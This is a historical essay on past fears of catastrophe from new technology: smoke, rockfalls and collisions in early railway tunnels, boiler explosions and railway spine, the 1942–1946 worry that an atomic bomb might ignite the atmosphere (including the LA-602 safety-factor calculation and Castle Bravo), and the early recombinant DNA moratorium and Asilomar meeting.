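Lardner did worry about breathing in tunnels, but for a different reason. A locomotive fire gives off carbon dioxide and some carbon monoxide, which kills by taking oxygen's place in the blood. In the open the wind carries these gases away, but in a tunnel they linger. Locomotives ran through very few tunnels in the mid-1830s, so there was little experience to go on.

In an essay that *The Times* quoted in January 1836, Lardner compared two existing tunnels. The Leeds tunnel was 700 yards long, 22 feet wide and 17 feet high, with three ventilation shafts. About 400 passengers a day went through it and generally did not object. The Glenfield tunnel, near Leicester, was about a mile long, with eight shafts. Lardner had often been through it behind a locomotive and found it very annoying even in a closed carriage. He thought passengers on a busy line would never put up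 with it. He wanted a shaft at least every 200 yards, although Glenfield already came close to that. Pragnell explains the difference more convincingly by pointing out that Glenfield had room for only a single track, and that smoke always lingered in such narrow tunnels.

In April 1836 John Herapath, who edited the *Railway Magazine*, told readers to avoid tunnels altogether and called them "holes of impurity". He recalled a trip through the Leeds tunnel in which the train hit some scaffolding with a noise like artillery, and the passengers thought they were about to die. He preferred to run trains over hills on steep inclines, even at greater expense.

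Herapath also stood to gain. Pragnell found that he was the assistant engineer of Nicholas Cundy's line, one of the competing proposals for a railway from London to Brighton. Cundy advertised a route without tunnels and warned that the loss of life from tunnels had been great. No passenger had yet died in one, so he must have meant the labourers who dug them, but a nervous reader would probably not have realised that.

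Doctors also warned about tunnels. One told a House of Lords committee in 1836 that he would not let his patients go to Brighton by any railway with a tunnel. He said the stagnant air would hold the gases from the coke and the "effluvia of passengers", and might carry scarlet fever or smallpox. Parliament approved a line with five tunnels.

Two other doctors, Davy and Rothman, inspected the Leeds tunnel and found nothing wrong with its air, temperature or noise, though they acknowledged that many people disliked the dark. Another group of doctors, which included a lecturer in chemistry, rode several test trains through the new Primrose Hill tunnel in London. They reported that the air stayed clear for many feet above their heads, and that the danger was no greater than on an open railway or a turnpike road. Herapath printed these reports in April 1837 as the best "specimens of twaddle" yet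 seen on the subject. He did not raise the fair objection that Primrose Hill was not yet open to regular traffic, so the doctors had breathed the smoke of only a few trains in good conditions.

Francis Coghlan supported the doctors' case with a figure in his 1838 guidebook to the London and Birmingham Railway. Even without ventilation shafts, he wrote, one train would contaminate only 1/450 of the air in a tunnel, and the air of a crowded church was a thousand times more harmful. The church comparison is an exaggeration, but the fraction is about right. A locomotive of the time burned roughly 40 pounds of coke a mile, which uses up about 180 cubic metres of air. A mile of double-track tunnel, 24 feet wide, holds about 72,000 cubic metres, so the train would use up about 1/400 of the air.

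At that dilution the exhaust is nearly harmless. Even if one part in fifty of it were carbon monoxide, as from a badly burning fire, the tunnel air would contain only about 45 parts per million, and American safety rules still allow workers to breathe 50 parts per million for a whole shift. But Coghlan's fraction is an average for a single train, and it assumes that the smoke mixes evenly and the train keeps moving. In 1862 an American engineer, visiting on behalf of Massachusetts, found that one train climbing through the Box Tunnel filled it with "perfect darkness" despite its shafts. He concluded that a fast train running downhill with its steam shut off cleared the smoke better than any shaft.

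The greatest danger came when a train stopped in a tunnel. In January 1850 one lost power and was stuck for ten minutes in the Blackheath tunnel in London. Later that year another stood there for nearly an hour with about 700 people on board. One of them said they had scarcely enough air to breathe, but all survived. In March 1944 an overloaded steam train stalled in the Armi tunnel in southern Italy, and carbon monoxide killed more than 400 people. Lardner and Herapath had identified a real hazard but greatly overestimated its effect on an ordinary journey. The doctors who contradicted them were right about ordinary journeys but had not examined those in which a train stalled in a tunnel.

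### The roof of the Box Tunnel

Passengers also feared that a tunnel would fall on them. In May 1842 members of the Institution of Civil Engineers discussed a paper by the engineer Charles Nixon, who argued that a tunnel through solid, unlayered rock needed no masonry lining. The geologist William Buckland disagreed. He predicted that repeated shaking from trains would bring down the bare rock over parts of the Box Tunnel, which had opened the year before, and do "some dreadful damage". A correspondent of *The Times* urged the railway's owners to listen to him.

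Charles Pasley, the government's Inspector General of Railways, examined the tunnel that August and, in an exhaustive report, declared the unlined parts "perfectly strong and safe". In March 1845 rock fell on the track. While workmen were clearing it, two more falls came down on them, including a block weighing about a ton. A mail train was waiting at the tunnel mouth. Traffic resumed after six hours, and for a time the company offered nervous passengers a horse-drawn carriage over the hill.

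Further rockfalls closed the tunnel in 1895, when 700 tons came down, and in 1906, after which the company lined another section with brick. It spent a month on more lining in 1916. Buckland was right that rock would fall but too gloomy about the consequences, since Pragnell records no passenger killed by any of these falls. Pasley could truthfully say that the roof was sound when he inspected it, but one inspection could not test Buckland's claim about what years of vibration would do.

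A lining did not guarantee safety either. In 1854 part of the roof of the fully lined Bramhope tunnel in Yorkshire collapsed onto the locomotive of a passing train. The driver and fireman escaped.

### Collisions

Early railways kept trains apart by time. After one train left, the signalman waited, often five minutes, before sending the next. This worked as long as the first train kept moving. If it broke down in a tunnel, the driver behind couldn't see it, and smoke could hide its lamps.

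A letter to *The Times* in October 1841, a few months after the Box Tunnel opened, described how a breakdown inside it might lead to a crash. The first fatal collision in a British tunnel happened ten years later, at Sutton in Cheshire. An overloaded excursion train with about 900 people stalled, a second train tried to push it and stalled too, and a third ran into the back of them in the smoke at about 20 miles an hour.

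| Tunnel | Year | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | 1851 | Third train hit two stalled ones | 9 |
| Clayton | 1861 | Excursion train hit another that was backing out | 23 |
| Blackheath | 1864 | Passenger train hit a stalled ballast train | 5 |
| Welwyn North | 1866 | Goods train hit a stalled one, then a third hit the wreckage | 2 |

The engineers' answer was the block system, which divides the line into sections. Signalmen telegraph each other when a train enters or leaves a section, and never allow two trains into the same one. Alfred Ogan recommended the telegraph in an 1855 book on preventing collisions, and complained that inspectors' good advice was getting lost in parliamentary reports. He had a recent example from the Stoke tunnel on the Great Northern Railway, where two coal trains had collided in December 1853. The company was slow to install the telegraph there,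 and after another collision in March 1854 the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways, censured it for the delay.

The telegraph did not remove human error. At Clayton tunnel, near Brighton, a telegraph linked the signalmen at each end. When a train entered too soon after another, the signalman at the south end waved a red flag but was unsure whether the driver had seen it. He asked his colleague whether the tunnel was clear. The colleague had just watched the first train leave and answered yes. But the second train had stopped inside and was reversing to find out what was wrong. The south signalman waved in a third train, which hit it.

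Deaths were still few compared with the number of journeys. Ogan gave figures of 233 people killed and 453 injured on the railways in 1854. Passengers made about 111 million journeys that year, so there was about one death for every 480,000 journeys. This is an upper bound on the risk to a passenger, because the dead included railway staff. Pragnell counted 63 tunnel incidents in Board of Trade records from 1839 to 1870, 14 of them fatal. The early figures may be too low. In 1839 *The Times* suspected companies of hiding accidents, and reported that one had dismissed an inspector for talking to a journalist.

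Parliament regulated the railways in stages. An 1840 act created the railway inspectorate and required companies to report accidents that injured people, and an 1842 act let the inspectors delay the opening of an unsafe line. For decades afterwards, inspectors could only recommend better signalling. Parliament made the block system compulsory on passenger lines in 1889, a few weeks after a runaway excursion train at Armagh in Ireland killed about 80 people.

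Critics also warned about locked carriage doors. Companies locked passengers in to stop them from jumping or falling out, and one critic in Parliament called the practice "pregnant with danger to vast numbers". In May 1842 an axle broke on a crowded train from Versailles to Paris. The carriages piled up on the burning coals of two locomotives, and more than fifty people died, many of them because they couldn't get out. French railways then stopped locking the doors.

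### Boiler explosions

People also worried that locomotive boilers would explode, and some did. *Locomotion*, which had pulled the first train on the Stockton and Darlington Railway, exploded in 1828 and killed its driver. In 1831 the fireman of the *Best Friend of Charleston*, one of the first locomotives in regular service in America, grew tired of the safety valve's hiss and held it shut. The boiler burst and he died.

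Most of the danger in a boiler comes from the hot water. At a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, water does not boil until about 170 degrees Celsius. If a plate splits, the pressure drops at once, leaving the water far above its new boiling point. About an eighth of it flashes into steam, producing more than 200 litres of steam for every litre of water, and the expanding steam hurls pieces of the ironwork outward. Plates split because they had rusted thin, because the water had run low and the metal over the fire had softened, or because somebody had interfered with the valve.

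On British railways a boiler explosion usually killed the crew and spared the passengers, who sat farther back. Explosions on steamboats were much deadlier because passengers slept and ate above the boilers. The United States Commissioner of Patents reported 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848 that killed more than 2,500 people. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a strong one in 1852, which required pressure tests, licensed engineers and federal inspectors. In Britain, factory owners in Manchester formed an association in the 1850s to inspect one another's boilers, and the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade. Experience had already shown that the fear was justified, and inspection reduced the danger.

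### Railway spine

The legend of delirium furiosum has a real counterpart, which doctors called railway spine. From the 1860s British doctors saw people who had walked away from a railway crash with no visible wound and fallen ill days or weeks later with pain, weakness, numbness, poor memory and bad sleep. The condition also mattered in court, because injured passengers were suing the companies, and from 1846 the families of the dead could sue too.

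The London surgeon John Eric Erichsen gave the first full account in *On Railway and Other Injuries of the Nervous System* (1866). He believed that the jolt of a collision damaged the spinal cord in ways too small for a surgeon to see. A watchmaker had told him that a dropped watch usually keeps working if its glass breaks, but often stops if the glass stays whole. Erichsen thought the same might be true of people who came out of a crash without a broken bone.

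Herbert Page, a surgeon to the London and North Western Railway, replied in 1883 that doctors rarely found the damage Erichsen described, and that fright alone could produce most of the symptoms. The companies liked this theory because juries were less likely to pay for fear than for an injured spine, and their lawyers also suggested that claimants were pretending. According to *When the World Shook*, observers at the time noticed that Erichsen tended to testify for passengers and Page for the companies. Hörnemann, who writes for a railway museum at Lette in Germany, is similarly sceptical of a company doctor who found engine drivers in excellent health and gaining weight, and would sooner have believed a doctor whom the railway did not pay.

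Compensation also complicated the evidence about patients. In 1879 the German doctor Rigler reported that complaints of this kind had become more common after an 1871 law made railways liable for injuries. Some people may have exaggerated, and the law may also have given people who were already ill their first reason to see a doctor.

In June 1865 the novelist Charles Dickens was on a train that ran off a viaduct at Staplehurst in Kent, and he climbed down to help the injured and the dying. He was unhurt, but until his death five years later he suffered faintness and sudden terror on trains and even in cabs. He had no compensation claim that would have given him a reason to exaggerate. Doctors today would probably call his condition post-traumatic stress, which suggests that Page was nearer the truth about the cause, although Erichsen was right that passengers with no visible injury could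 be seriously ill.

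## The atomic bomb and the burning of the atmosphere, 1942 to 1946

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. Three years earlier, a physicist working on the bomb had asked whether an atomic explosion might start a nuclear fire that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Railway engineers could learn from accidents, but the physicists had to rely on calculation because a single accident of this kind would have killed everyone.

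The feared burning of the atmosphere was nuclear fusion, not combustion with oxygen. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. Fusion, which powers the Sun, joins light nuclei together. Nuclei are all positively charged and repel one another, so they rarely fuse unless they are moving very fast, as they do in an extremely hot gas. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb heated some air enough to start fusion, and the energy released heated the surrounding air just as much, the reaction would keep spreading.

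### Teller's question

In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion might ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller pursued the idea for a decade, and it led to the hydrogen bomb. In July 1942 he took it to a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, California, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists seven others who attended, including Emil Konopinski, who proposed adding tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, to the fuel.

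Hans Bethe, the leading authority on fusion in stars, was also there and described what happened in a 1991 interview, which the science writer John Horgan (2023) published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air, since two nitrogen nuclei could collide, turn into carbon and oxygen, and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was soon convinced, as was Oppenheimer when he came back.

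Compton was at his holiday home on a lake in Michigan. He later recalled that Oppenheimer was worried about hydrogen in the sea as well as nitrogen in the air, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that the two men agreed that more experiments were needed. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote that they had decided nobody must ever make the bombs unless the theorists reached a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

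Bethe told the story as a joke, calling the idea "absolute nonsense". In a comment that Horgan reprints, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by 1991 and played down how much work and lingering concern there had been in 1945.

### Who knew and who decided

The few people who knew of the question before the test included the Berkeley theorists, Compton, and some senior staff at Los Alamos. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes one scientist complaining that the risk "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", where every so often someone would notice it and send the question back down. "Washington" may have meant only the project's own administrators. The former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the scientists were more worried than they later admitted,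 found no evidence that they ever raised the matter with civilian leaders.

The people building the bomb also judged whether it was safe to test, in secret and during a war, and no outside body checked their work. On the eve of the test, Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if it did, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, later wrote that this had annoyed him. Fermi was joking, but the chemist James Conant, one of the project's administrators, wrote that the flash was so long and bright that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe said that he never thought about the atmosphere at the test and worried instead that the initiator, a part he had helped to design, would fail.

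The question also came up in Germany. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Speer's remark that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the Earth might become a glowing star under his rule. Inside Science attributes Germany's decision not to pursue the bomb mainly to logistics, though the anecdote is sometimes told as if this fear had stopped the project.

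### The public argument of 1946

The question of whether a bomb could ignite the air or the sea became public within months of Hiroshima. AI Impacts writes that the public knew nothing of the risk until many years later, but that is true only of the wartime deliberations. Time reported that Bethe had told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that such ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In March 1946, as the Navy prepared to test bombs against ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, Bethe (1946) published a longer answer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

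He argued that a bomb contains many times more inert material than active material, which lowers the temperature it can pass on to its surroundings. The air or water around a bomb of that time would reach about a million degrees, compared with some 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in stars, the most important nuclear reactions take millions of years, at least 10¹⁴ times longer than an explosion. A star can sustain them because its heat escapes so slowly, but a small volume of hot water would quickly radiate its energy away.

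Bethe also considered how far to trust the theory. He was extrapolating to energies lower than those usual in laboratories, where experiments had always confirmed the theory for light nuclei. The chief danger was a resonance, an energy at which a reaction becomes unusually likely. He allowed for the strongest possible resonance and still found the reaction many powers of ten too weak. He counted the fact that stars contain the same elements and do not explode only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperature inside stars also depended on theory. He wanted a new calculation before any test of a much improved bomb.

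That month the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, wrote to Bethe about the Navy's planned underwater explosion. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe was "exceedingly weak". He most feared that the public would turn against science if it learnt that scientists had taken the risk on thin evidence. Officials passed the letter to Groves, but nobody has shown that it changed the tests.

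### Gains against losses

The fullest early calculation that survives is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote at Los Alamos. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Bethe recalled that Konopinski had done good calculations before the test, and LA-602 probably resembles them, but it cannot show exactly what the scientists knew in July 1945.

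Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. If it is above 1 at every temperature, a nuclear fire cannot keep itself going.

They gave temperatures in millions of electronvolts (MeV), a unit of energy. One MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. They expressed the chance of a reaction as a cross section, which is the target area one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns. A barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly the area of a circle as wide as a large nucleus.

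Very little had been measured about collisions between nitrogen nuclei, so the three adopted a policy of exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure:

- **Every sufficiently hard collision causes a reaction.** They took the whole geometric size of the colliding nuclei, about 2 barns, as the cross section. Measured reactions of neutrons and alpha particles with nitrogen reached only about an eighth of a barn even at their peaks.
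- **Every reaction gives the most useful energy.** They credited each one with 17.7 MeV, the yield when two nitrogen nuclei become magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Fusion into silicon yields more, but it is rare and releases the extra energy as gamma rays, which escape.
- **The energy goes to the nuclei first.** In reality some would pass directly to the electrons, which radiate it away.
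- **The energy stays where the reaction releases it.** They ignored its escape from the hot region at this stage.

With these assumptions, a nitrogen nucleus gains energy at a rate of

½ × *N* × *σ* × *v* × 17.7 MeV

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross section (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) and *v* is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of *T* MeV, the speed is about 5.9 × 10⁸ × √*T* centimetres a second, so the gain comes to 0.42 × √*T* MeV per microsecond for each nitrogen nucleus.

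Fast nuclei lose energy to the much lighter electrons, which give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them. This radiation, called *bremsstrahlung* (German for "braking radiation"), carries the energy out of the hot region because air is transparent to it. The electrons radiate so strongly that they stay far cooler than the nuclei.

At 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees, the formula gives a gain of about 1.3 MeV per microsecond. The smallest safety factor the three found was about 1.6, just above this temperature, so the losses there were a little over 2 MeV per microsecond. They called this narrow margin the only disquieting feature of their result.

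The safety margin is far wider at lower temperatures, provided the cross section behaves as theory predicts. Below about 8.6 MeV, two nitrogen nuclei do not have enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion and can fuse only by quantum tunnelling, which becomes rapidly less likely as the energy drops. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did the calculation both with a constant cross section of 2 barns and with the physicist George Gamow's rule for how quickly tunnelling declines. As a rough illustration, under Gamow's rule only about one collision in two hundred would lead to fusion at 1 MeV, which raises the safety factor into the hundreds.

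 At 0.1 MeV, still more than a billion degrees, it raises the factor to something like 10²⁰.

### Heating enough air

To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would have to heat a large volume of air to a high temperature, because a small pocket of hot air loses its fast particles before they can react. The alpha particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so the heated ball would need about that radius. Such a ball contains some 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy from the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy would be available for this, which raises the requirement to about 150,000 tonnes, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

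Fusion into carbon and oxygen needs a ball of hot air only about 7 metres in radius, because those heavier fragments stop sooner. A much smaller bomb could heat this ball, since it contains several hundred times less air. But the reaction releases about 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, which raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7.

The three physicists thought that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb. Even so, they concluded that reaching the dangerous temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even with a bomb that large, the fire would lose additional energy as it grew, because X-rays escaping a large ball of hot air would hit electrons and take energy from them, an effect called inverse Compton scattering. This would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

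They also considered hydrogen, since a bomb over the ocean might throw up clouds of steam, and found that its reactions with nitrogen could not add enough energy to matter.

The 1946 Los Alamos paper "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but that some "less simple mode of burning" remained possible. Even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, the paper called further work highly desirable.

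### Later checks

Teller himself asked for one of these checks in 1951, before the first test of a full hydrogen bomb, when he had the physicist Gregory Breit and his group redo the problem from first principles. According to Wellerstein, they improved parts of the method and reached essentially the same conclusion.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who took the measurements, was not told what they were for. The measured fusion cross section was smaller than the one Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed.

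In November 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the warning in the *Bulletin*, under the title "The Ultimate Catastrophe". Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, replied that December at a government official's request, in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975). His staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, using a nitrogen cross section of five times the geometric size above the barrier and 1 barn far below it, a value they knew was far too high. The reactions died out almost at once, after producing less than 2.5 per cent of the original explosion's energy.

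Batzel also gave a simpler argument, which does not depend on the cross section, that air is too thin to stay hot enough to sustain fusion. If all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused and the heat then spread between matter and radiation, the temperature would be below 1.5 thousand electronvolts, or about 17 million degrees. More than 99 per cent of the energy would be in the radiation.

To test whether a bomb could ignite the sea, Batzel's staff assumed a 500-megaton source and more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium. In their calculation, fusion added 0.006 per cent to the energy, and Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible". Livermore had an interest in that answer, but he relied on cross sections from published experiments that other physicists could repeat. In 1979 two of his colleagues, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that burning an ocean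 would take twenty times as much deuterium as the Earth's seas contain and an explosion of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested, by the Soviet Union in 1961, yielded about 50 megatons.

Wiescher and Langanke re-examined the question in 2024 and agreed that the air would lose energy faster than fusion could release it. They explain that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, far too cool for nitrogen nuclei to overcome their repulsion. They also describe a reaction that the 1946 analysis left out, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. This reaction does not help a fire spread, but weapons tests roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s.

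### Three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of the bomb vaporising the Earth at more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was "slightly less", and the project went on. She also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

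When Dudley repeated the figure, Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, another version of Horgan's interview with Bethe, reports Bethe's view that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

Nobody has found a wartime calculation that produces the figure of three in a million, and LA-602 contains no probability. AI Impacts argues that Compton probably did set the threshold, because he lived for three more years and never disputed the article. That is weak evidence, since people often leave magazine articles uncorrected. Compton's own memoir also states the condition without a number. Horgan's retelling changes the figure to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

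Bethe and Buck may also have been talking about different things. Some probabilities describe nature, such as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next hour. If you watch a million such atoms, about that share of them will decay. Ignition of the atmosphere is different, because if the United States had exploded a thousand identical bombs in the same air, either none or practically all of them would have ignited it. In that sense Bethe was right that probability doesn't come into it.

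A person can be unsure of something that is not random. Someone who multiplies two long numbers by hand may be only 99 per cent sure of the answer, although the product is fixed. A figure such as three in a million makes sense only as a measure of this kind of doubt, the chance that the physicists had made a mistake or missed a reaction. The figure can differ from one person to another. According to Bethe, Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so Compton had reason to be less sure.

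Teller described the same doubt in an October 1945 letter to Fermi. He wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and wanted it to look safe by comparison, but his remark about the first test fits the guarded ending of LA-602.

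The actual chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero for all practical purposes, so three in a million is too high as a physical probability. It still looks too low as a measure of doubt in 1945, because few people could honestly claim to make fewer than three serious mistakes in a million new calculations, especially when nobody had measured the main reaction. Physicists and philosophers later expressed this point as a formula in the debate over particle colliders.

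Even the low figure would have been a significant risk. AI Impacts multiplies it by the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 and gets about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

### Castle Bravo

Weapons physicists made a serious mistake on a related question nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test called Castle Bravo. The expected yield was 6 megatons and the actual yield was 15, according to a caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb.

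The fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Natural lithium has two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses readily with the deuterium. The designers were counting on this reaction. They treated lithium-7, which made up about 60 per cent of the lithium in the bomb, as almost inert. But fusion of deuterium with tritium releases neutrons of about 14 MeV, and neutrons that fast can break lithium-7 apart as well:

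lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

The lithium-7 therefore supplied extra tritium and also returned a neutron that could cause another reaction. The additional fusion produced more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

The error in Bravo's predicted yield, a factor of two and a half, is larger than the smallest safety factor in LA-602, but the two groups treated poorly known reactions in opposite ways. Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate of the yield and set the rate of one such reaction close to zero. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper bound on the energy gained, so they set the rate of theirs as high as it could plausibly go. A surprise in the nitrogen cross section could therefore hardly have overturned their conclusion, but a reaction missing from their list could have, and Bravo showed that experts did miss reactions.

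Bravo's fallout spread over inhabited islands to the east. American forces evacuated more than 200 Marshall Islanders two or three days later. Many had already suffered nausea and itching, and skin burns and hair loss appeared about two weeks after the explosion. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the announced danger zone. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

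## Recombinant DNA, 1972 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that an altered bacterium would escape from a laboratory and spread cancer or another disease. The physicists of 1942 had kept their worry secret, but the biologists published theirs and asked colleagues to stop certain experiments until someone had studied the risk. Over the next few years researchers used volunteers and mice to test whether altered bacteria could spread disease in the way they had feared, and most biologists changed their minds.

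### Joining and copying DNA

Genes are stretches of DNA, a long double-stranded molecule. Restriction enzymes cut DNA at particular short sequences, and an enzyme called ligase joins cut ends together. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves separately from the main chromosome. If a biologist splices a foreign gene into a plasmid and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants inherit the gene. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide every twenty minutes, so a single cell can have a billion descendants by the next morning.

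Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, led the group that first joined DNA from different organisms in a test tube. *Biochemical Method for Inserting New Genetic Information into DNA* (Jackson, Symons and Berg, 1972) describes how the group cut open the ring of DNA from SV40, a monkey virus. They attached a tail of one repeating chemical unit to its ends and a tail of the matching unit to the ends of a second piece of DNA. The tails stuck together, and enzymes filled the gaps. The second piece held the *E. coli* genes for digesting the sugar galactose and genes from a virus that infects bacteria.

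In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, made recombinant DNA much easier to produce, putting it within reach of any competent laboratory. They cut plasmids with an enzyme that leaves matching sticky ends, joined them, and grew them in *E. coli*. Cohen and other colleagues soon put toad genes into the bacterium. Cohen wrote in *The Manipulation of Genes* that they called their composite molecules chimeras, after the mythical creature that was part lion, part goat and part serpent.

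### Berg's plan and the feared epidemic

Berg had intended to put his SV40 molecule into *E. coli* next. SV40 seemed harmless in monkeys, but according to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, the plan shocked some scientists because the virus caused tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned human cells cancerous in the test tube.

Robert Pollack heard of the plan in June 1971, while teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. He worried that bacteria carrying the virus's genes could give people cancer. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) says that he and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a warning letter to the journals *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it. Pollack and others also spoke to Berg, who postponed the experiment. Berg's team joined the DNA molecules but did not put the tumour virus's DNA into *E. coli*,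 though some retellings, including *A Controversy On Tape*, an article on the oral history of the debate, say it did.

For the experiment to start an epidemic, a whole series of things would have had to happen:

1. A laboratory worker swallows or inhales the bacteria, or they escape down a drain.
2. They survive in somebody's gut, or pass their plasmid to bacteria that do.
3. The virus's DNA leaves the bacteria, enters human cells and makes some of them cancerous.
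4. The bacteria spread from person to person faster than they die out.

Some of these steps were plausible in 1971. People pick up gut bacteria from one another, and bacteria exchange plasmids. Many of the biochemists entering the field had little training in handling microbes, and some still drew liquids into glass tubes by mouth.

Polio vaccine grown in monkey kidney cells had already exposed an estimated 10 to 30 million Americans to live SV40 between 1955 and 1963. Studies of these people have found no clear rise in cancer, which is reassuring, although poor records of who received contaminated vaccine weaken the evidence. The studies could not settle whether bacteria carrying SV40 DNA were safe, because bacteria, unlike a vaccine, could multiply in the gut and spread for years.

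### The moratorium of 1974

Berg organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The best-known Asilomar conference came two years later. According to the 2025 history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale complained at the 1973 meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He thought the search for a cure justified some risk, even if five or ten people died.

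That June, biologists at another meeting, the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids, heard about the Cohen and Boyer method and decided to make their concerns public. The National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg to chair a committee. Its letter, signed by eleven scientists including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment:

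- putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into bacteria that did not naturally carry them
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids that could copy themselves in bacteria

The committee asked biologists only to think carefully before cloning animal genes, which might contain hidden pieces of tumour virus. It had no legal power, but AI Impacts reports that biologists kept to the moratorium even though many disagreed with it.

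### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to lift the moratorium. The organisers also invited lawyers, who spoke on the last evening about who would be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to lift the moratorium without new rules, but nearly everyone else voted for a containment system that ranked experiments as minimal, low, moderate or high risk and required stricter precautions at each level. They agreed to keep postponing the riskiest experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

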